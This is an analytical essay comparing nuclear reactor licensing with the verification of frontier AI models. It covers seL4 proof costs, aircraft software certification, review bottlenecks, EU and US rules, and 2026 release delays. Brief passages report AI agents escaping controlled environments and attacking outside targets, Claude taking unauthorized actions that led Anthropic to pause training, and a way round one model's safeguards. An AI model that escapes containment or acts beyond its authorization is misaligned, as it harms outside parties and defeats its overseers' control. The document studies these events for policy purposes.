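Developers seldom need to repeat a whole training run, because they can save copies of the model along the way. If testers find a fault, engineers can go back to the last copy without it and continue from there. Reactor builders have no such copies to return to. Suppose a fault is equally likely to enter at any point in a four-month run. If testing happens only at the end, the company will have to repeat two months of training on average. Monthly testing would reduce that to half a month. According to *Domestic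 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments may soon require independent evaluations throughout training. These evaluations would add interruptions but could prevent much larger ones later.

Waiting for approval should cost an AI company less than retraining a model. An unfinished reactor has no other use, but a data centre can run older models or train the next one while reviewers examine the latest. It stands idle only if the company has no other work for it or a regulator stops training.

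The company does lose sales during a delay, and its short product cycle makes the loss worse. A reactor that opens late can still run for its full 60 years, but if a model has six months before a successor replaces it, a two-month review uses up a third of its time on the market.

However, this holds only if the successor arrives on its original date. If reviewers take two months over every model and the company can develop the next one in the meantime, every release comes two months later, but the delay does not grow and each model still has six months on sale. If the company had to wait for one approval before beginning the next training run, the delay would grow with every model. Whether a regulator lets companies begin the next model during a review could therefore matter more than how long the review takes.

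### What is easier with software, and what is harder

Once a company has verified a model, it can copy the model at almost no cost, and the test results apply to every identical copy used in the same way. By contrast, EDF could not reuse all of Flamanville's test results at Hinkley Point C. But each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is in some respects a first of its kind, so its developer still has to verify it.

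Copying a model also copies its faults, so a million customers could all have the same hidden error. The problem is worse if the developer monitors the model with a second AI trained on similar data, because both may miss the same danger. HSE objected to the EPR's control system for much the same reason.

A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it first to a small group, monitoring its use, and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This allows some verification to happen during use, which would be unacceptable for a reactor's basic safety. Staged release could save months, provided that early failures are small and the developer can still withdraw the model.

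A model that anyone has been free to download cannot be recalled. Anderljung and colleagues add that models can leak or be stolen before release, which is one reason they consider licensing development as well. *Certified Safe* warns that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson's essay refers to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from controlled environments and attacked outside targets. A check just before release would come too late to prevent accidents like these.

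Governments could respond by requiring permission before a large training run begins, an idea that *Domestic frontier AI regulation* also discusses. This would make AI regulation more like nuclear regulation, because officials could stop the developer at several points, each time leaving expensive equipment idle. The earlier approval is required, the weaker the argument that software avoids the reactor builders' problems.

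The greatest disadvantage for AI is that engineers understand it less well than they understand reactors. Folz found hardly any new technology in the EPR, and the reactor's designers could calculate how most of it would behave. The problems Hatz lists for regulators of AI include the opacity of the models and uncertainty about what counts as safe. Without an accepted method for deciding how much evidence is enough, a cautious regulator could always ask for more.

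Testing can replace some of the missing theory. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in N uses, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. Reaching HSE's usual limit for computers, one failure in 10,000 uses, would take about 30,000 trials, which an AI developer can automate. But the calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Running more trials also won't test a rare combination of events that no tester thought of. For AI, agreeing on what the evidence proves may therefore take longer than gathering it.

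### Whether competition would cut verification short

The arguments so far assume that someone makes the developer wait. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. On this view, a developer with a demanding verification plan would probably cut the verification short and release almost on schedule.

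At Vogtle, the inspections that Southern Nuclear postponed later delayed the project only because the company could not load fuel without them. An AI company that skips a test will not be delayed in this way unless someone has the power to block the release. Without that power, the company can release on time while the public bears the risk. A record of punctual releases would therefore be poor evidence that verification causes little delay.

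Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

Competition over AI has already put pressure on reactor regulation. In the AI Now Institute report *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that nuclear projects, which often take ten to twenty years, cannot safely match the pace of AI, and that the American government is rushing them to supply data centres with power. They add that AI companies' investments in their own nuclear suppliers may create conflicts of interest. The institute opposes the policy, but its account gives a reason to doubt that strict rules would survive an AI race unchanged.

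A rule that bound every company in a country would remove part of the pressure, because none would lose ground to domestic rivals by waiting. They could still lose ground to foreign ones. AI Impacts doubts that foreign companies would quickly take over, because centres of innovation are hard to move. It notes that Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but that those vaccines were less effective. It also concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can send a finished system abroad as a file. A developer that expects a foreign rival to release a model in three months has a strong reason to press for a two-month review, even if a sound one would take six.

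## What verified software and existing AI rules show

Programmers have been proving software correct for decades, so some of the costs of verification have been measured. The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the small core program that controls what every other program on a computer may use. In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires.

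### What the seL4 proof cost

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts its proof at about 165,000 lines, or 200,000 with the supporting libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, counts about 25 person-years for the whole project. The proof took about 20 of those, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) uses a narrower figure of about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code, roughly $3m in total.

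Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, a fifth of the work that went into the part of the proof specific to seL4. The team still considered the proof cheap. It cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for a high level of security certification. At that rate, certifying the kernel would have cost $87m and would not have proved the code correct. The rule of thumb is weak evidence, especially because the team citing it was promoting an alternative.

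The team also predicted that a second kernel of the same kind would take 8 person-years, including the proof. If that is right, about two-thirds of the original effort was first-of-a-kind work.

Some of the money spent on the proof replaced spending on ordinary debugging. Before the last stage of the proof began, students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

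A study of the seL4 proofs and other large ones suggests that the work of proving a program correct grows with the square of the size of its specification. Doubling the specification would therefore take four times the work, so adding staff would not easily solve the problem. Dividing the specification into ten equal, independent parts would cut the work to a tenth, because each part would need only a hundredth of the original effort. Engineers can design an operating system that way, but nobody can divide the weights of an AI model into ten parts that do not affect one another.

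### What it cost to change the kernel afterwards

The team kept changing seL4 while proving it, and recorded how much proof each change made it redo.

| Change | Size of the change | Work to prove the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | small | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new command combining existing ones | one day to design and write | less than a person-week |
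| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | altered 12% of the prototype and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| "Reply capabilities", a faster way for programs to answer one another | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

The last change was small but took a lot of work because it broke assumptions on which much of the proof relied. Similarly, at Hinkley Point, extra control cabinets led to extra floors. In both cases, the amount of work depended more on how much else relied on the changed part than on the size of the change.

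DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this in a 1979 paper, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, where they wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." The seL4 record suggests they were too pessimistic, since two of the four kinds of change took little effort. But a developer can't always tell beforehand which kind a change will be.

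### Aircraft software

Most certified aircraft software has not been mathematically proved correct. Aviation regulators in America and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C, which requires software to meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause a crash and 26 if its failure would be a minor problem. The developer must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. If a requirement changes, engineers can follow the links to find what they must check again.

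The standard also limits how much testing is required. If a decision in the code depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests. Even at the strictest level, the developer only has to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which can take as few as 11 tests. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough.

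Manufacturers seldom publish what certification costs them, but the Boeing 737 MAX gives some idea of how long it takes. After two crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020. The main correction was to a flight-control program that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Regulators also reviewed wiring and pilot training, and the pandemic slowed the work, so the software accounts for only part of the 20-month grounding. The original program had worked as Boeing designed it. Better checks of the code against the design would not have found the mistake, because it was in the design itself.

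### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. AI has since helped to produce a far longer proof, with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released this proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

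At the seL4 team's pace, writing 17 million lines of proof would take 1,700 person-years. That figure is so high mainly because the first version was long-winded, as a version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines. The shorter proof would still have taken 7.6 person-years at that pace, not counting the time to discover it. The comparison is rough, since Lean differs from the language used for seL4 and computing time also costs money.

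Checking was also fast. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he had confirmed both the long and the short version by computer. Reviewers don't have to read every line of a Lean proof. They need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checking program accepts it. If a regulator could review AI systems this way, the shortage of expert reviewers would matter much less.

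AI should also reduce the work needed to change proved software. Needing a year of specialist work to repair a proof is a serious obstacle, but an AI could try thousands of repairs while the checking program rejected the bad ones. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't test this ability, because its statement has been fixed since 1859, whereas software customers often change their requirements.

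### Why "safe behaviour" is hard to prove

The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement. It concerns a function ζ of a complex number s, and says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and the real part of s lies between 0 and 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Every term has a definition that mathematicians agree on. A similar statement about an AI model M might be that

for every input x, the output M(x) is not in H,

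where H is the set of harmful outputs. The inputs are easy to define, since they are just strings of text or other data up to some length. Nobody can write down H. The same explanation of how a virus infects cells could help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, so whether it belongs in H depends on who reads it and what they do next. A developer could define H as a list of banned words and prove that the model never produces them, but the model could still give dangerous advice in other words.

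Even seL4's original specification did not cover time, so the kernel could satisfy it perfectly and still leak secrets through how long programs take to run. These leaks are possible because one program may slow another in a way that depends on the data. The seL4 researchers at first thought it infeasible to prove their absence, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023). By the time researchers took up the problem, the existing proofs ran to well over a million lines. They had to change as few of those lines as possible, so they built a separate model for reasoning about time.

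Proof is more promising for the systems around a model than for the model itself. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the seL4 kernel correctly enforces access control, meaning that a program can use only what it has permission to use. This property is exact, and it would help contain AI agents like those that escaped from test environments in 2026. A proved kernel could stop an agent from breaking through the kernel itself, but not from using an internet connection that an engineer had given it by mistake.

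### Whether human review is the bottleneck

If most safety evidence can't take the form of a proof, someone has to judge it. AI now produces code faster than before, so software companies are an early test of whether human reviewers can keep up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that review need not delay the work. However, a firm reverses a change only if it notices a problem, so reviewers may also have been checking changes less carefully before approving them.

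According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A simple model shows what those figures could mean. Let f be the share of the work on a release that consists of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, releases speed up by a factor of

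1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

Setting this equal to 1.3 gives f ≈ 36%. The other 64% would include review and testing, as well as deciding what to build and talking to customers. In this model, even instant coding would speed up releases by at most 56%. The estimate is rough because it uses the top of the reported range for coding activity, and more coding activity does not always mean faster coding. The figures are consistent with review being a bottleneck, but they do not separate review from the rest of the 64%.

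Handing the review to AI would remove the bottleneck if AI judged well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Wang reran the test on newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), the models scored near chance or, in one case, below it.

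Choosing a research proposal is different from checking a safety case, and a model may be better at finding a specific error than at judging the value of an idea. But a reviewer of a safety case must also decide which arguments to believe, which is closer to what *TASTE* measures.

Adding human reviewers improves accuracy more than adding model reviewers. If three people each make the right choice 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. Under the same assumption, three models that are each right 60% of the time reach only 65%, and that figure is optimistic because similar models tend to share mistakes.

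### What happens when an approved system changes

Changes caused serious problems in reactor licensing, and lawmakers have already written rules for changes to AI systems that need some form of approval. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to assess whether the systems comply with the law before selling them. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the company described beforehand do not count as substantial.

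For most high-risk systems, the company carries out the assessment itself. A new assessment therefore adds work, but the company does not have to wait for official approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for medical devices, with a stronger check. Since 2022 American law has let a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes each intended change, the tests the changed device must pass, and the risks the change could create. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

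A manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the new version finds 93%, the manufacturer must keep the old one. The method works because there is one task and the manufacturer can measure how well the software does it. A general-purpose model has no single score of this kind.

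| | Changes allowed without new approval | Other significant changes | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor licence | Lower-level details, if they stay within certain limits | Amendment by the NRC | 223 days on average at Vogtle |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes described in the first assessment | New assessment, usually by the company | No official decision in most cases |
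| FDA change control plan | Changes in the approved plan that pass its tests | New application to the FDA | Target of 90 days for the commonest type of application |

The FDA's 90 days is a target and excludes the time a company spends answering questions, so it is not directly comparable with Vogtle's measured average.

The number of changes that need approval matters as much as the time each one takes. If an AI company changed its model every two weeks and each change took 223 days to approve, about 16 changes would be waiting on average. If a plan approved in advance covered 90% of the changes, that number would fall to 1.6. Such a plan could also have helped at Vogtle, for example by covering several arrangements of reinforcing bars before crews began to place them.

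The EU has different rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the maker of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is clear and quick to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

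### What the rules require now

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems have also run late. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of them, and August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to the later dates in May 2026. Postponement leaves the public with less protection for longer. It also spares companies from having to design products to meet a rule that nobody yet knows how to apply, as French manufacturers had to.

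Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code assesses the most serious risks of its most capable models and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases each one. If it sends an interim version by then, it may send the full report up to 15 working days later. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

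In the United States, the government relies on voluntary promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

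| What each company has promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | end of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | end of December 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safeguards | end of December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those safeguards | end of January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | end of January 2027 |

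The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep every promise in the table and still release several models before its first audit is complete. Unlike reactor licensing, the accord has no step at which unfinished checks would stop the company from going ahead.

The US government also tests some models before release under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to license models or require permission for them, as the law firm blog Alston Privacy explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence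 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

Thirty days is short by nuclear standards, but companies face unpublished rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner calls the scheme licensing in practice, whatever the order says. A developer that cannot read the rules cannot design for them, and will learn of some requirements only after training the model.

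### How long releases have waited

The time companies spend on testing has varied widely. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test the company's newer models. No rule change explains the difference, so competition is the most likely reason.

In 2026 several companies slowed down again, as did the government.

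| What waited | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | about four months, February to June | Anthropic |
| Public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | no fixed period, from June | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Anthropic's riskier training on unreleased models | several weeks in the summer | Anthropic |
| Some OpenAI training | two weeks | OpenAI |
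| Anthropic's newest model | six weeks from November, perhaps longer | Anthropic |

Mythos is the clearest case of a delay for safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Anthropic had the models in February but at first let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. It released them generally in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Testing therefore accounted for only part of the wait, because Anthropic also had to build protection against something dangerous the models could do. This is the AI equivalent of a late safety change to a reactor design, but it was prompted by the product's own abilities rather than by a regulator.

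Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The four-month wait did set Anthropic back, but the company has a reason to emphasise this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says a reputation for responsible practice helps it recruit staff.

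The government's interventions were less predictable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have included them in a schedule. Within weeks of an order that created no licensing power, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The same month, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their release. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*, officials blamed a way of getting round Fable's safeguards that Anthropic had not considered serious.

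Safety incidents also interrupted work before release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after three incidents disclosed in July, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Most of this training resumed within weeks, but some was still waiting for staff to review it or for better monitoring tools. As with Olkiluoto's control system, there were too few people and tools to check the work.

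Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the November delay as a delay to the model's release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay to training. Both may be right. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had separately limited its own employees' use of a new model. The difference matters because a delay to training also pushes back later models.

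Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. Outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can examine a model during development, which should leave less to discover just before release. Amodei has said the six weeks could become longer if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.
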